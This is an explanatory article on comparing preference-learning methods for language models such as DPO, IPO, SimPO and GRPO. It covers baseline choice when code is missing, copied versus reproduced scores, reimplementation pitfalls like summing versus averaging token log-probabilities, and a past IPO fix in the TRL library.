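# Comparing preference-learning methods fairly when code is missing: baselines, reimplementations and reporting norms

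## Preference-learning methods and what it takes to compare two of them

Preference learning is a stage in training a language model. Developers take pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked by a person or another model, and adjust the language model to make responses like the better ones more likely. Researchers have proposed many methods for this adjustment, and they usually support a new one with a table in which it outscores older ones. The older methods often come without usable code, so researchers have to leave a method out, copy its published score or rebuild it from the description. Any of these choices can put the wrong method at the top of the table.

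A model trained only on bulk text continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the base model Llama 3.1 405B is given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produces "George W. Bush" and then drifts into senators, treaties and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later training stages, answers in two sentences and stops. The first of these stages is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses token by token. Preference training usually comes next. It works on whole responses and, unlike SFT, includes examples of what to avoid. Many current pipelines then add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

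### Preference pairs, the reward model and PPO

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The classic way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out in three phases. Developers start with SFT. They then sample pairs of answers from the SFT model, have people choose between them, and fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice:

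$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards imply that people pick each response half the time, and a reward gap of 2 implies that they pick the higher-reward response about 88% of the time. Fitting the reward model means minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset.

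In the last phase the language model itself learns to maximise reward minus a penalty for drifting:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, called the policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets its weight as a penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could start generating text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

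Text consists of discrete tokens, so gradients cannot flow from the reward back through a sampled response into the policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead learns by sampling and scoring. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the code subtracts $\beta(\log\pi - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from each score. PPO then makes responses more likely if they score higher than a value network predicted. A PPO run therefore involves a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value network, and generates text throughout training, so there are many places where an implementation can be weak.

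### The DPO, IPO and SimPO losses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, gets rid of both the reward model and the sampling. It starts from a known result: the best possible policy under the objective above is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which nobody can do. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the reward-model loss with the language model standing in for the reward model. Write the gap between the two log-ratios as

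$$h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

with $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training. The DPO loss for one pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta h).$$

The gap $h$ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one, relative to the reference model. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows, but more slowly once the pair is in the right order. DPO has no separate penalty for drift; according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the constraint enters implicitly through the reference model. A run with the wrong reference model therefore optimises a different objective, and the formula contains no check for this. Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* that training on the gap alone can also lower the probability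 of the preferred response, as long as the probability of the rejected response falls faster.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, objected to the "without limit". Suppose the data contain only wins for one response over another. The Bradley–Terry model can match such certainty only with an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy then gives the loser zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$. Small samples make this likely, since a response that people prefer 80% of the time can easily win every one of its few recorded comparisons. Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the open-ended push with a target:

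$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

where $\tau$ does the job of $\beta$. Overshooting the target costs as much as falling short of it. Take a pair with $h = 5$. Under DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is about 0.47 and training goes on widening the gap. Under IPO with $\tau = 0.1$ the target is exactly 5, the loss is zero and the push stops; with $\tau = 0.5$ the target is 1 and training narrows the gap again.

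Even this short formula appears in several versions. Azar and colleagues put an extra factor $\tau$ in front of the square, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, moves $\beta$ inside the bracket, which multiplies the whole loss by $\beta^2$. All the versions have the same minimum, but when $\tau$ or $\beta$ is 0.1, the gradients of these two are ten and a hundred times smaller, respectively, than those of the version above. Some optimisers largely cancel such factors, but anyone who takes the formula from one source and the learning rate from another should check that the scaling matches.

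Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the reference model from the loss altogether:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\Big)$$

The length $|y|$ counts tokens, so SimPO rewards the model for giving the preferred response a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, by a margin of at least $\gamma$. The method was motivated by a mismatch in DPO, which trains on the ratio of the model's probabilities to a reference model's, even though generation uses no reference model. The SimPO paper found that in almost half of the training pairs that a DPO model's own reward ranked correctly, the preferred response still had the lower average log-probability.

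SimPO divides a response's total log-probability by its length, because each additional token lowers the total. For example, a 100-token response with a total of −80 and a 200-token response with a total of −180 differ by 100, but their per-token averages differ by only 0.1. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, SimPO's score in one of their setups fell from 21.5 to 11.9, below DPO's 15.1. DPO and IPO do not divide by length. Their ratio to the reference model offsets part of the length effect, which is one reason it matters whether a program sums or averages log-probabilities.

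$\beta$ thus means different things in different methods. In DPO, as in the RLHF objective, it sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Its counterpart in IPO sets a target, and in SimPO, which has no reference model, $\beta$ only scales the reward. Meng and colleagues recommend values between 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO, with $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. Rafailov and colleagues tried 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 in one of their DPO experiments. Running DPO and SimPO at the same $\beta$ for the sake of fairness probably handicaps one of them.

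### The chain from method to score

In a result such as "DPO 15.1, SimPO 21.5", each score depends on the loss formula and also on the base model, SFT checkpoint, preference data, loss code, training library, hyperparameters, decoding (how the trained model picks its tokens) and judge, so the difference between the scores may not come from the formulas alone.

Meng and colleagues trained models with DPO and SimPO in four setups and scored them on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions. The language model GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own. The figures are win rates in per cent, corrected for answer length.

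| Setup | SFT model, before preference training | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base (7B) | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 6.4 |
| Mistral-Instruct (7B) | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3-Base (8B) | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct (8B) | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 4.4 |

The choice of loss changes the score by 4 to 6 points within a setup, but the score for DPO alone varies by 25 points across setups. Copying a DPO score from a different setup can therefore make SimPO look much better or much worse than it is. SimPO trained on Llama-3-Instruct would lead the DPO score from Mistral-Base by almost 30 points, and SimPO trained on Llama-3-Base would trail the DPO score from Llama-3-Instruct by 18.

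The four setups do not show which link changed the results, because several links differ at once. In the Base setups, Meng and colleagues trained their own SFT models on public data and used an existing preference dataset, UltraFeedback. In the Instruct setups, they used off-the-shelf models. Each model wrote five new responses per prompt, and a separate scoring model picked the best and the worst. They note that they did not know whether the off-the-shelf models had gone through only SFT or a complete RLHF pipeline.

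Implementation and decoding choices also affect comparisons. In the SimPO paper's test, SimPO used about 10% less GPU memory than DPO. That advantage is partly due to the code, because a footnote says DPO could match it if the reference model were run separately, which is not standard practice. In a summarisation task, Rafailov and colleagues found that PPO won 57% of comparisons with human-written summaries at sampling temperature 0 (the least random setting), but could fall to the level of the untuned base model at high temperatures.

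The judge's prompt can change which method wins. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare summaries from DPO and PPO. DPO won 47% of comparisons when the prompt asked only which summary was better, and 54% when it also asked which was more concise. Human raters preferred DPO 58% of the time, so the second prompt came closer to their judgment, but a team that tried only the first would have reported that DPO narrowly lost. The strength of the PPO baseline is a separate question.

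The links are also not independent. Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, a newsletter post from late 2023 by a member of the team behind the Tülu 2 models, notes that GPT-4 both rated the responses in UltraFeedback and judged the models trained on it. The post calls this a possible, hard-to-measure form of contamination. A method that fits the training ratings more closely might score better with that judge for this reason alone.

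A claim about a loss therefore holds only if the other links are equal, or if someone has shown that their differences do not matter. Identical hyperparameters do not make a comparison equal when methods have different useful ranges, so Meng and colleagues tuned each baseline separately. ORPO, which combines SFT and preference training in a single stage, can start from a base model, but they started it from the same SFT checkpoint as the other methods and report that this gave it better results. This departed from ORPO's own recipe but, on their account, made the comparison fairer.

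### Where a baseline's number comes from

A *baseline* is an existing method, or a model without the new training, that authors compare a new method with. In the table above, DPO and the SFT model are baselines for SimPO. An *official implementation* is code that a method's authors release; Meng and colleagues released theirs along with their trained models. A *reimplementation* is code that other people write from the paper's description. A *reported number* is a score that authors copy from the original paper, and a *reproduced number* is one they get by running the method again, with official code or their own.

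The distinction matters for IPO. Azar and colleagues tested it only on toy problems with two to four possible actions and no language model, and they wrote "Source code not provided" in their conference checklist. Anyone who wants to include IPO in a table of language-model results therefore has to produce the score themselves. Meng and colleagues did, and IPO scored between 3 and 7 points below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four setups. This may well hold for IPO in general, but their table alone only shows how IPO performed as they ran it, and Azar and colleagues provided nothing to check it against.

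Reproduced numbers also vary in how much they were checked. Meng and colleagues thank one researcher for advice on reproducing KTO, a method that learns from individually labelled responses, and another for helping to verify their runs of CPO, which trains without a reference model. They mention no such help for most of the other baselines in their table.

### How open preference training began

RLHF became widely known when ChatGPT was released in late 2022, but outsiders could not copy the pipeline behind it. A year later, Interconnects still described staff at OpenAI and Anthropic as working by trial and error rather than from clear recipes, and wrote that even what little people understood was "generally not shared". Many groups were struggling to build an open version when Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023. According to Lambert, most openly available "aligned" models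 at the time had been through only SFT.

The core of DPO's loss fits in four lines of code, but researchers took until about the autumn to find data and settings with which it worked well. Much of the difficulty was the learning rate. The successful runs used $5\times10^{-7}$, which is 600 times smaller than a common default of $3\times10^{-4}$. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, was the first DPO model to attract wide notice. The Allen Institute for AI then copied Zephyr's hyperparameters for Tülu 2 and trained a 70-billion-parameter model successfully on the first attempt.

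A competent team using an ordinary learning rate could thus have tested DPO fairly in the summer of 2023 and found that it barely worked. Zephyr and Tülu 2 can also be compared only as whole systems. They shared the loss, the preference data and nearly all the DPO settings, but Interconnects lists differences in base model, SFT data and codebase. Zephyr used the DPO code in TRL, Hugging Face's training library, while Tülu 2 used a separate implementation in another framework. The Tülu 2 team also had only one run, lasting several weeks, to judge from, and chose its third pass over the data "for mostly vibes reasons".

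Variants followed quickly, many of them one-line changes to the loss. Azar and colleagues posted IPO on 18 October 2023. When Meng and colleagues released SimPO in May 2024, they compared it with eight earlier objectives: RRHF, SLiC-HF, DPO, IPO, CPO, KTO, ORPO and R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to DPO. They reported that many of the variants showed no advantage over standard DPO. On the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score, six of the seven earlier alternatives scored below DPO in all four setups, while R-DPO beat it in three, by 0.5 to 2.3 points.

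## Choosing baselines when a rival method has no released code

Meng and colleagues could compare SimPO with eight earlier objectives because they ran all eight. Often, though, a rival method's paper links to no code, or to a repository with nothing usable in it. Authors can then omit the rival, copy its score, reimplement it, or run the version in a shared training library. Each choice biases the comparison, often in a predictable direction.

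### How often code is missing, and why

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, examined 55,377 accepted papers from five machine-learning and computer-vision conferences between 2021 and 2025. Their software extracted the web links from each paper, and a language model picked the likeliest code link and classified what the downloaded repository contained. Their counts give these shares of accepted papers, in per cent, for the three machine-learning conferences:

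| Conference | Training or test code, 2021 | Training or test code, 2024 | Training or test code, 2025 | Training code, 2024 | Training code, 2025 | Model weights, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 48 | 52 | 51 | 49 | 45 | 22 |
| ICML | 31 | 44 | 44 | 40 | 39 | 16 |
| NeurIPS | 38 | 51 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 17 |

Using a method as a baseline requires its training code. With only test code and weights, researchers can score the released model but cannot train the method on another base model or dataset. More than half of the 2025 papers at each conference lack training code, so their methods cannot be used as baselines as they stand.

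Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a marked decline in code sharing at all five conferences in 2025, but their counts for ICML don't show one. The steep fall in training code at NeurIPS coincides with a jump in failed downloads, from 858 to 2,067, so some of the fall may be due to wrongly identified links.

The code-release rate depends heavily on the counting method. For the same three conferences in 2024, Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025) report 19.5% in *Paper2Code*, because they looked only for GitHub links in abstracts. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025) reports 3,474 repositories, which would be about 39% of the accepted papers if each belonged to a different paper. Hicsonmez and colleagues searched whole papers and found 49%.

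Language-model research seems to do better. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) identified 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 that used open-weight language models run locally. Three quarters linked to code or a project page. Of the 6,098 links that led directly to GitHub, 460 pointed to repositories that were deleted, were empty or contained only documentation, and another 1,778 pointed to repositories that did not specify the required software environment. Neither audit separates out papers that train models on preferences, so their rate of sharing code could be higher or lower.

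Released code can fail too. *ReproRepo* (2026) collects 7,553 reproducibility complaints that users filed in the repositories of 1,149 papers, out of a pool of 12,686.

Hicsonmez and colleagues name three common reasons for withholding code: the authors had no time to clean it up, the developer has left, or a company refuses for legal or security reasons or to slow down competitors. They reject the first two because untidy code also casts doubt on the results. They argue that company secrecy gains only a little time if the paper contains enough detail to rebuild the method, and that the paper has little scientific value if it does not. A common compromise is to release weights and test code, but this does not help anyone who needs a baseline.

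Released code also needs upkeep. Pape and colleagues surveyed 200 programs and services for running language models and found that 44 had received no changes to their main branch for six months. Research code usually has fewer users and maintainers than these tools, so it probably falls out of date faster. Authors do have some incentive to release and maintain their code. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with code receive more than twice as many citations on average, though they do not claim that the code is the cause.

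Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, looked for a public implementation or an independent reimplementation of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) but found neither. Rosset and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Direct Nash Optimization*. In each round, the model writes five answers to each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo rates them along with an answer of its own, and a DPO-style update trains the model on pairs with clearly different ratings. In spring 2024, Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* complained about papers with "ridiculous benchmarks" and no model weights that people went on using, naming DNO and Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which a model rates its own answers.

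### Leaving the rival out

Omitting a rival can never lower the new method's place in the table. Hicsonmez and colleagues know researchers who, on principle, never compare their work with a paper that has no code. This policy rewards authors who release code, and it prevents a score that nobody can check from blocking the publication of a new method. But it also excludes methods for reasons that have little to do with their quality. If companies are more likely to withhold code for their best methods, the remaining rivals will be easier to beat.

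A new method can appear to be the best because it was compared with only a few rivals. Suppose it has eight rivals, four of which are better. If researchers pick three rivals at random, the new method comes out on top only when all three are from the weaker half, which happens in 4 of the 56 possible selections, or 7%. The chance rises to 21% with two rivals and 50% with one. Researchers who choose three after seeing all the scores can make the new method come out on top every time. Choosing whichever methods have code is less dishonest, but it isn't random either.

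A long list of baselines can also mislead. A new method could have beaten the six DPO alternatives that trailed DPO throughout the SimPO comparison and still lost to DPO, which was a year old by then. The strength of the best baseline matters much more than the number of baselines. A table of results supports the claim that a method beat the listed rivals as the authors ran them, but calling the method "state of the art" requires a further argument that the missing methods are weaker.

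### Copying the reported number

One advantage of a copied score is that it comes from people who knew the method and wanted it to do well. It is a demanding baseline for the new method when the conditions match, but they rarely do. Lambert considers the choice among DPO variants far less important than the initial model and the data. If he is right, a copied score mostly reflects those rather than the rival method.

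The main results table in the DNO paper mixes sources in this way. Rosset and colleagues marked DPO and SPIN, which treats reference answers as always better than the model's, as their own runs. Self-Rewarding Language Models has no such mark, so its score is presumably copied. On AlpacaEval 2, before any correction for length, DNO won 25.0% of comparisons and Self-Rewarding won 20.4%. But DNO trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4 Turbo's answers and ratings, while the Self-Rewarding model had 70 billion parameters and a different starting point. The gap reflects differences between whole systems, so it doesn't show which training method is better.

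The table has no length-corrected score for Self-Rewarding because computing one requires the model's answers, which a published win rate does not include. Those answers averaged 2,552 characters, compared with 2,228 for DNO's, so the correction might well have widened the gap between the two methods.

Two papers may report different scores for identical weights because they ran the model in different programs. Pape and colleagues changed only this program, keeping the model, prompts, decoding settings and hardware fixed. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems in the reference software and 61.9% in Ollama, a popular alternative. Much of the difference came from two Ollama defaults, which added an extra token at the start of the prompt and penalized repetition. Of the 2,257 papers without a code link, only 820 named the program that ran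 the model. Anyone who copies a score from the rest cannot tell whether their own setup is comparable.

### Comparing two methods through DPO

Authors sometimes avoid raw scores and copy a rival's lead over a shared baseline. Suppose method A beats DPO by 3 points in one paper and method B beats DPO by 4 points in another, each with a standard error of 1.5. Suppose also that both papers used the same base model, data and judge. Subtracting one lead from the other gives

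$$(B - \mathrm{DPO}_2) - (A - \mathrm{DPO}_1) = (B - A) + (\mathrm{DPO}_1 - \mathrm{DPO}_2)$$

where each symbol stands for a score and the subscripts mark the paper in which DPO was the baseline. The left side is 1 point in B's favour. If the two errors are independent, its standard error is $\sqrt{1.5^2+1.5^2}\approx 2.1$, and the 95% interval runs from about −3.2 to 5.2. The results are therefore compatible with B being five points better and with A being three points better. For a 1-point gap just to clear zero, each standard error would have to shrink to about 0.36, which takes roughly 17 times as many independent measurements.

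More measurement can't remove the last bracket in the formula, which is the difference between the two papers' DPO runs. If the DPO run in B's paper was 2 points weaker than the one in A's paper, an apparent 1-point lead for B means B is actually 1 point worse. The indirect gap reflects the difference between A and B only if both teams ran DPO equally well. B's team has little reason to notice that its DPO run is weak, since a weak baseline makes B look better.

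The two papers will usually have different setups, and the subtraction then also assumes that a method's lead over DPO is the same in both. SimPO's lead over DPO varied by 2.6 points across the setups of Meng and colleagues, which is more than the gap the subtraction is supposed to detect.

### Rebuilding the rival

Reimplementing a rival method lets authors test it on the same model and data as their own, but tends to understate its performance. Authors have usually spent months on their own method and have much less time for someone else's. They also have more reason to look for mistakes when the rival scores suspiciously high than when it scores low, because only a high score threatens their paper. Errors in the rebuilt loss code can weaken the rival further.

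Careful people fail at reimplementation too. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that Edward Raff tried to rebuild 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the official code. He succeeded with 63.5%, counting a success when at least three quarters of a paper's claims held up. When the original authors helped, the rate rose to 85%. Seo and colleagues' system, which uses language models to write code from a paper, scored roughly 45% on a public benchmark in 2025; newer models may well do better. Reimplementation can also be slow, even for PPO, one of the best-documented algorithms in the field. A member of the Tülu team reports in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that getting a working PPO implementation took "a few short grad student weeks".

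Tsai and colleagues reported their failed reimplementations honestly. To compare DNO with other methods, they wrote their own versions of several baselines, including SPPO, a self-play method, and online DPO, which applies DPO to fresh answers from the model in training. These two performed worse than the model they had started from. Tsai and colleagues had tuned only the learning rate for them, and they drew no conclusions about either method, when they could have presented both results as wins for DNO.

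A rebuilt baseline may also differ from the method it is named after. The "SPIN-style" baseline in the same study always treats a stronger teacher model's answers as better than the model's own, while the original SPIN recipe uses answers from the SFT dataset instead of a teacher's. Tsai and colleagues explain the difference, but a reader who copies only the row label and the score will leave it out.

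Missing training details can affect a reimplementation's score more than any change to the loss. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that drops PPO's value network and scores each sampled response against others to the same prompt. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its R1 reasoning models, and published weights and a report but not the full training recipe. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran plain GRPO on the base model Qwen2.5-32B and scored 30 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, where DeepSeek had reported 47 with the same base model. They concluded that the R1 report had probably left out critical training details. They then changed how the algorithm clips its updates, samples prompts, averages the loss over tokens and treats over-long answers, and reached 50.

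Their new recipe therefore leads the reproduced GRPO number by 20 points and the reported one by 3. Yu and colleagues gave both numbers, and they released their code and data. If they had printed only their own GRPO run, readers would have credited the new recipe with 17 points that DeepSeek already had. Printing reproduced and reported numbers in adjacent columns takes almost no effort, and a large gap between them is a sign that one of the two runs had something the other lacked.

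### Using a library's version

Using a training library avoids most of this work. Its methods share data handling and much of the code for computing log-probabilities, which reduces accidental differences between them. By mid-2024, TRL's DPO trainer offered seven loss functions, according to Interconnects. But a fault in shared code can weaken one method or all of them, and the same post notes that some practitioners considered the open tools for large-scale RLHF largely broken.

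The library supplies the loss, but the settings may still be unsuitable. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025), for example, runs all its baselines in TRL and sets β to 0.01 for every method that has a β, with γ at 10 for SimPO and CPO. In SimPO's published formula, the loss begins to level off only once the preferred response leads the rejected one by about γ/β in average log-probability per token. At the settings that Meng and colleagues recommend, such as β = 2 and γ = 1, that threshold is 0.5. At β = 0.01 and γ = 10 it is 1,000, which no realistic training run will reach. If the paper used the published formula, its SimPO baseline pushed every pair apart at nearly constant strength throughout training. The resulting score is weak evidence about SimPO, even if the library's code was correct.

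Shared settings also favour the authors' own method if they chose those settings while developing it.

### Baselines that need nobody's code

Some comparisons need nothing from the rival method's developers. The simplest is with the model before preference training. Tsai and colleagues could tell that their SPPO and online DPO runs had gone wrong because the trained models did worse than this baseline, and a working method should not make the model worse.

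Further SFT is another possible baseline. Rosset and colleagues trained their starting model further by imitating only the preferred responses. This raised the model's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score from 10.8 to 11.6, while DPO reached 19.5, so imitating good answers explains little of DPO's gain in that setup. The check matters most when a method learns from a stronger model's answers, because imitating those answers might work as well. Tsai and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that SFT directly on GPT-4's answers beat the AI-feedback pipelines they studied. Tsai and colleagues did not run this control for DNO, so their results don't show whether SFT would have done as well.

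For methods that choose which data to train on, the natural baseline is a random choice. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested this baseline in online DPO. At each step, the model writes several answers per prompt, a selection rule picks pairs of answers, a judge labels the better answer in each pair, and a DPO update follows. They compared two selection rules with the same labelling budget. The random rule draws pairs uniformly. The active rule keeps the prompts on which the model is most uncertain, measured by the entropy of its answers, then takes the pairs whose answers differ most in the model's implicit DPO reward. They used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, data on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, and several judges. Each configuration had 625 training steps and three seeds.

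Across the 27 combinations of dataset, judge and model in their results, random selection had the higher average win rate against the SFT model in 17. Many of the differences are within the spread between seeds. The results on general instructions show how much depends on the judge. The table gives win rates against the SFT model in per cent, with the standard deviation over seeds:

| Judge | Model | Random selection | Active selection |
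|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 ± 0.1 | 49.0 ± 0.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1 ± 2.7 | 51.6 ± 1.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4 ± 1.3 | 49.1 ± 1.5 |
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 45.9 ± 25.8 | 53.4 ± 1.9 |
| Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6 ± 22.4 | 61.5 ± 7.0 |
| Skywork | Gemma-2B | 53.0 ± 3.1 | 56.0 ± 10.5 |

With the GPT-5 models as judges, random selection led by 4 to 6.5 points. With Skywork, an open reward model, active selection had the higher average for all three models. But two of the random-selection averages had standard deviations above 20 points, which a single bad run can produce when there are only three seeds.

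Active selection did seem to protect a fragile model in another setting. When Gemma-2B trained on the harmlessness data with two other reward models as judges, random selection lowered its average accuracy on standard benchmarks by about 10 points with one judge and 12 with the other, again with a very large spread. Active selection left it almost unchanged. However, one cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection.

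Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, their own adaptation of earlier proposals, so a better-designed rule might still beat random selection. Comparing with random selection also can't settle which of two active rules is better. But random selection has no selection settings to tune and takes only a few lines to write, so a loss to it is hard to blame on a bad reimplementation.

The SFT model is a less reliable baseline when the judge is weak. In one Gemma-2B run, the trained model returned an empty string for all 16 sampled prompts from step 500 onwards, but the reward model still gave it a win rate of more than 70% over the SFT model.

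## How a reimplemented loss can differ from the published method

A researcher who reimplements a preference-learning method usually starts from the loss formula in its paper. The formulas for DPO and IPO use one log-probability per response, $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, but a language model produces one probability per token. The researcher has to decide which tokens to count, how to combine their probabilities and which frozen model to compare against. Papers often omit these details, so two implementations of "the IPO loss" can push a model in opposite directions.

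### Summing or averaging over tokens

The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. DPO and IPO, read literally, therefore need sums. SFT losses usually average over tokens, so a programmer who reuses a function from SFT code can easily get an average without meaning to. *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (2024) contrasts the two conventions and proposes a new operator for averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment losses in a principled way.

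In IPO, the choice between summing and averaging log-ratios over tokens can reverse the direction of training. Suppose $\tau = 0.1$ (most code calls this setting β), so the target gap $1/(2\tau)$ is 5. The preferred response has 200 tokens and a summed log-ratio to the reference model of +10, while the rejected response has 100 tokens and a summed log-ratio of −8. With sums, the gap is 18, so training shrinks it toward 5. With averages, the gap is 0.05 − (−0.08) = 0.13, so training widens it.

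| | Summed | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of the preferred response | +10 | +0.05 |
| Log-ratio of the rejected response | −8 | −0.08 |
| Gap $h$ | 18 | 0.13 |
| Loss $(h-5)^2$ | 169 | 23.7 |
| Effect of the next update | narrows the gap | widens the gap |

If the code sums token log-probabilities, the model has overshot the target, and the loss pulls it back towards the reference model. If the code averages them, the model is still far short of the target, and the loss pushes the two responses further apart. The program gives no error in either case.

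The averaged version also changes what β = 0.1 means. Reaching the target average gap of 5 would require, for example, that every token of the preferred response become about 12 times as likely as under the reference model and every token of the rejected one 12 times less likely. Most tokens in fluent text are already too probable for a 12-fold increase. Training could still reach the target by making the rejected response extremely unlikely, but an ordinary run will probably stay far below it. In that case, the loss pushes the gap upward with nearly constant strength throughout training, and the gap never reaches the stopping point that motivated IPO. For the averaged loss to reach its minimum at a gap of 0.13, τ would have to be about 3.8.

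DPO has no target to overshoot, so averaging can't reverse its direction on this pair, but it does change how hard the loss pushes on pairs already in the right order. At β = 0.1, a summed gap of 18 cuts the push to 28% of its starting strength, while an averaged gap of 0.13 leaves it at 99%. Averaged losses therefore need a much larger β, which is one reason the recommended values for SimPO start at 2.0.

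There is still a case for averaging in IPO. With sums, the target is the same for a 20-token response and a 2,000-token response, although the longer one can reach it with a hundredth of the change per token. Azar and colleagues' toy experiments can't show whether summing or averaging is better, because each "response" in them was a single action, so the sum and the average were equal.

### The correction to IPO in TRL

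Hugging Face added IPO to TRL's DPO trainer in the release *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer enhancements, automatic tags for xxxTrainer* and corrected it in version 0.7.11. In the notes for that version, *DPO important fixes*, the developers report that they "fixed issues with respect to IPO loss, leading to consistent results". They do not describe the error, but it was probably in whether log-probabilities were summed or averaged over tokens. In TRL's trainer for TPO, a related method, the IPO option now uses length-normalised log-probabilities, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*.

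In January 2024, Hugging Face published a comparison of DPO, IPO and KTO that used TRL. The accompanying files, *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, list two pairings of model and data: the SFT version of Zephyr with UltraFeedback, and OpenHermes-2.5 with OpenOrca. Each method ran with several hyperparameter settings. As practitioners remember it, IPO ranked low until Hugging Face corrected the loss. The release notes are consistent with that account, but they don't give scores from before or after the fix or name who found the error. They are good evidence that the loss was wrong, but they don't show how many places IPO lost because of it.

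The faulty version was available to anyone who installed TRL between the two releases. In March 2024, Argilla's tutorial series *RLHF and alternatives* still recommended installing TRL's development version for IPO "due to a discrepancy". An IPO score from those months is hard to interpret unless the paper gives the TRL version. Hugging Face's current *DPO Trainer* page equates β with the τ of the IPO paper but doesn't mention division by length, which a user would need to know to choose a sensible β.

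One library's interpretation of a formula can also spread to others. PyTorch describes the DPO loss in torchtune, another training library, as based on TRL's code, and at one point it included an IPO option. That module takes the log-probabilities of the responses as inputs, so whether they are sums or averages depends on code elsewhere. The module could therefore match the formula in the IPO paper line by line and still produce the wrong loss.

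A library may also offer a simplified version of a method under the familiar name. TRL's DPO trainer has 15 loss options. According to Hugging Face, its SPPO option approximates the algorithm by treating each preference as certain (1 for the winner and 0 for the loser), and its EXO option is a simplified version for pairs, while the full method compares more than two responses. The option that cites SimPO divides by length, but unlike SimPO, the trainer has a reference model and no setting for the margin γ, so scores from this option should not be reported as SimPO results.

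### Prompt tokens, endings and truncation

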